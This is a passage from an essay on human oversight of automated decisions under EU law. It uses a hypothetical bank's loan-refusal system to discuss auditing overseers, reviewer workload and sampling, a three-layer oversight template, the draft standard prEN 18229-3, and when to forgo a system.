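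The EDPS cites no trial of the six principles together, and it mentions a study suggesting that they may fail where the organisation's norms are biased. If everyone at the bank regards couriers as bad risks, three officers will approve a wrong refusal as readily as one would. Laux claims to offer only "a general scaffolding" for local arrangements.

### Auditing the overseer

The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of the overseers as well as the software. Auditors should examine how far overseers depend on the system's outputs, and whether they see an output before or after forming their own view. They should also check whether the screen is clear, whether overseers have enough time, and whether training and workplace culture encourage them to challenge the system. In Poland, an audit of the profiling software alone would have missed that local managers discouraged or prohibited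 changes.

The weak point is how auditors measure dependence. The EDPS's example is how often Spanish police accepted VioGén's risk level, which is only an override rate in another form. Langer and colleagues list better measures, including how well overseers detect wrong outputs and whether they then overrule them. They also suggest comparing different oversight designs. To apply these measures, an auditor needs files with known answers, which the bank could supply by planting errors.

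People affected by AI decisions can also help find errors. The EDPS recommends feedback forms, clear routes of appeal and anonymous reporting, and wants organisations to tell people what changed as a result. Ten complaints about sick pay might reveal a pattern of errors that no single loan officer would recognise. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University presented a more ambitious version called WeAudit, a platform built with users and industry practitioners that lets the public examine AI systems together.

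This seems sensible, but the EDPS cites no study in which audits of overseers led to fewer wrong decisions. An audit also doesn't fix problems by itself. If the auditor finds that the officer has only a minute per file, the bank still has to hire more officers or give her fewer files.

### What one officer can read in a day

The EDPS says that organisations must give overseers enough time, and that the amount depends on the task. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence. Suppose the bank's system makes 500 decisions a day and one officer has seven hours to check them, or about 50 seconds for each. If she takes ten minutes, enough to read the payslips and perhaps phone an employer, she can check 42. The bank would need 12 officers to spend that long on every file.

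If it won't hire them, it has to choose which files she reads. Suppose 2 per cent of the outputs are wrong, which is 10 a day. Suppose also that, with ten minutes per file, she corrects 60 per cent of the wrong outputs she reads. If she reads 42 files chosen at random, they contain 0.84 wrong outputs on average, so she corrects about 0.5 a day. If the software instead flags 42 doubtful files and 10 per cent of these are wrong, they contain 4.2 wrong outputs, and she corrects about 2.5.

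The next table adds a false-override rate of 2 per cent. In the last row, her assumed hit rate drops to 25 per cent when she rushes through all 500 files.

| What she reads | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 random files, ten minutes each | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10.3 |
| 42 flagged files, ten minutes each | 2.5 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| All 500 files, 50 seconds each | 2.5 | 9.8 | 17.3 |

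Reading every file corrects as many errors as reading the flagged files, but it also exposes her to 490 correct outputs that she could wrongly change. On these figures, reading random files does slightly more harm than good because so few of them contain errors.

Flagging leaves 5.8 of the 10 wrong outputs among the 458 files that nobody reads. The van buyer's file may well be one of them. Flags based on the model's confidence would probably miss it, but a flag for any payslip far below the others would catch it. The unread refusals would also count as solely automated decisions on the common reading of Article 22 of the GDPR.

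The EDPS accepts sampling where there are too many decisions to review each one, but warns that errors may go unnoticed among people outside the sample, especially if the system works badly for some groups. It also warns that sampling, as a check after the event, may come too late to prevent harm. It advises sampling every relevant group, checking more closely where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, using the findings to improve the system and the training, and being open about the method.

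A bank could follow some of this advice by giving the officer 35 flagged files and 7 chosen at random from the rest. She would correct about 0.4 fewer errors a day. But over a year of 220 working days, she would properly read about 1,500 unflagged files. She would find about 12 of the roughly 20 errors in them, perhaps enough to show that the flags miss people with sick pay.

The 10 per cent error rate among flagged files is an assumption, and a bank would have to measure its own. Flagged files may also be harder to judge, as were the questions a language model passed on to people in one experiment. Even if the officer's hit rate on flagged files fell to 30 per cent, she would correct about 1.3 errors a day, still more than with random files.

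### Three layers of oversight and a form to complete

After the officer corrects the van buyer's refusal, the software still misreads sick pay and may refuse someone else for the same reason. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone checks individual outputs and can change them before they do harm. In the systemic layer, developers or technicians study results across many cases and can retrain the model or change how people work with it. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. People in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass problems they can't deal with to another layer.

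The framework comes with a template for documenting all this. The organisation first describes the task, the AI system, its users and the setting they work in. The bank might write that the system reads incomes from payslips and refuses applicants below a cut-off, that it handles sick pay and couriers' earnings badly, and that the refusals go out at six. The organisation then describes the oversight in each layer. The table gives a shortened version of what the bank might enter.

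| Entry | Real-time: loan officer | Systemic: model team | Compliance: compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop wrong refusals before the letters go out | Find errors that recur across files | Check that lending and oversight follow the law |
| Technology | Payslips beside the income figure, with unusual ones marked | Refusals and overrulings by type of job | Complaints and reports from the other two layers |
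| Competence | Lending, payslips, the model's weak spots | Statistics, how the model uses income data | Lending and discrimination law |
| Authority | Reverse a refusal without a second signature | Repair the model or suspend automatic refusals | Order the bank to stop using the model |
| Monitoring | 42 files a day | Weekly | Monthly, and after a serious complaint |
| When to intervene | The income is wrong and the right figure clears the cut-off | Three overrulings in a month have the same cause | One group has far more wrong refusals than others |
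| Main risk | More flagged files than she has time for | Officers correct errors without reporting them | Nobody passes the problem on |

In the van buyer's case, the officer would reverse the refusal and use these entries to report the sick pay. After two more reports, the model team would look for other applicants with the same problem.

The template mainly addresses unclear roles and missing information. Gaube and colleagues completed it for a hiring system that scores recorded job interviews. The software may underrate applicants whose first language isn't English, because it transcribes their answers badly when the sound is poor. While filling in the template, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility for a problem to the other.

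It does less to reduce pressure, because although the form has room for an organisation's constraints, a bank could enter a target of 500 files a day without changing it. The hiring example also tells overseers to intervene according to their training, their duties and their own discretion, which gives them little more guidance than having no rule. A bank would need specific triggers like those in the table, and would have to test whether three overrulings a month is the right number.

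So far, only teams of the paper's co-authors have tried the template, on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that it exposed risks they might otherwise have overlooked. They did not measure whether overseers caught more wrong outputs afterwards. A bank with 40 branches could test this by introducing the completed plan in 20 of them, chosen at random, and planting the same errors in all 40.

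### The European standard for human oversight

A technical standard could turn proposals like these into requirements an inspector can check. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally recognised, its system is presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards for the Act.

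*AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the January 2026 working version of the draft standard prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC have since divided it. The draft they put out for comment in May 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has the subtitle "Logging", and human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), published that draft on 7 August 2026 and set 7 October as the deadline for comments.

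According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary by the British standards body BSI, the new part contains terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for every sector. It is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A standard for these organisations can specify a screen that shows the payslips, but it is less likely to settle how many files the bank gives its officer or how it appraises her. Workload and appraisal caused much of the damage in the Polish job centres.

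To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some late drafts can skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well, and that comments will then be left for the next version. If this applies to the draft prEN 18229-3, critics who ask for a measured hit rate may not get one until the second edition. Meanwhile, providers could comply with the first edition without anyone knowing whether systems that meet it help overseers catch more errors.

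### Deciding not to use the system

Suppose the bank gives its officers the payslips, ten minutes per file and protection from reprisals, then plants errors to test them. It finds that they overrule 10 per cent of wrong outputs (the hit rate) and 5 per cent of correct ones (the false-override rate). If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, the hit rate must be more than 49 times the false-override rate for overruling to reduce errors. Here it is only twice as high, so letting these officers overrule freely would add more errors than it removes.

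The bank could then openly let the system decide most cases, but it would have to meet the legal conditions for automated decisions and deal properly with complaints. Green would allow this for a well-tested algorithm and a decision that needs little judgement. If the system is untrustworthy, or the decision needs judgement that the system can't supply, Green would have people decide without it unless rigorous tests show that it helps them. The article in The Parliament Magazine likewise argues that nobody should use a system in its current form if overseers can't prevent its biases.

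Doing without the system makes decisions worse if the officers make more mistakes than it does. But Green points out that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean keeping the old procedure. The bank could use software to collect payslips and mark unusual ones, and leave the decision to the officer.

The choice is easier when there is nothing to check an output against. The EDPS says that organisations should reject systems such as emotion recognition in recruitment instead of relying on a human to limit the harm. Suppose the bank were offered software that rates applicants' honesty from their faces during a video call. The officer couldn't use a payslip or a phone call to an employer to check a rating, and even a repaid loan wouldn't show that the applicant had been honest in the call. More time, training or authority wouldn't help her, so the bank shouldn't buy the software.
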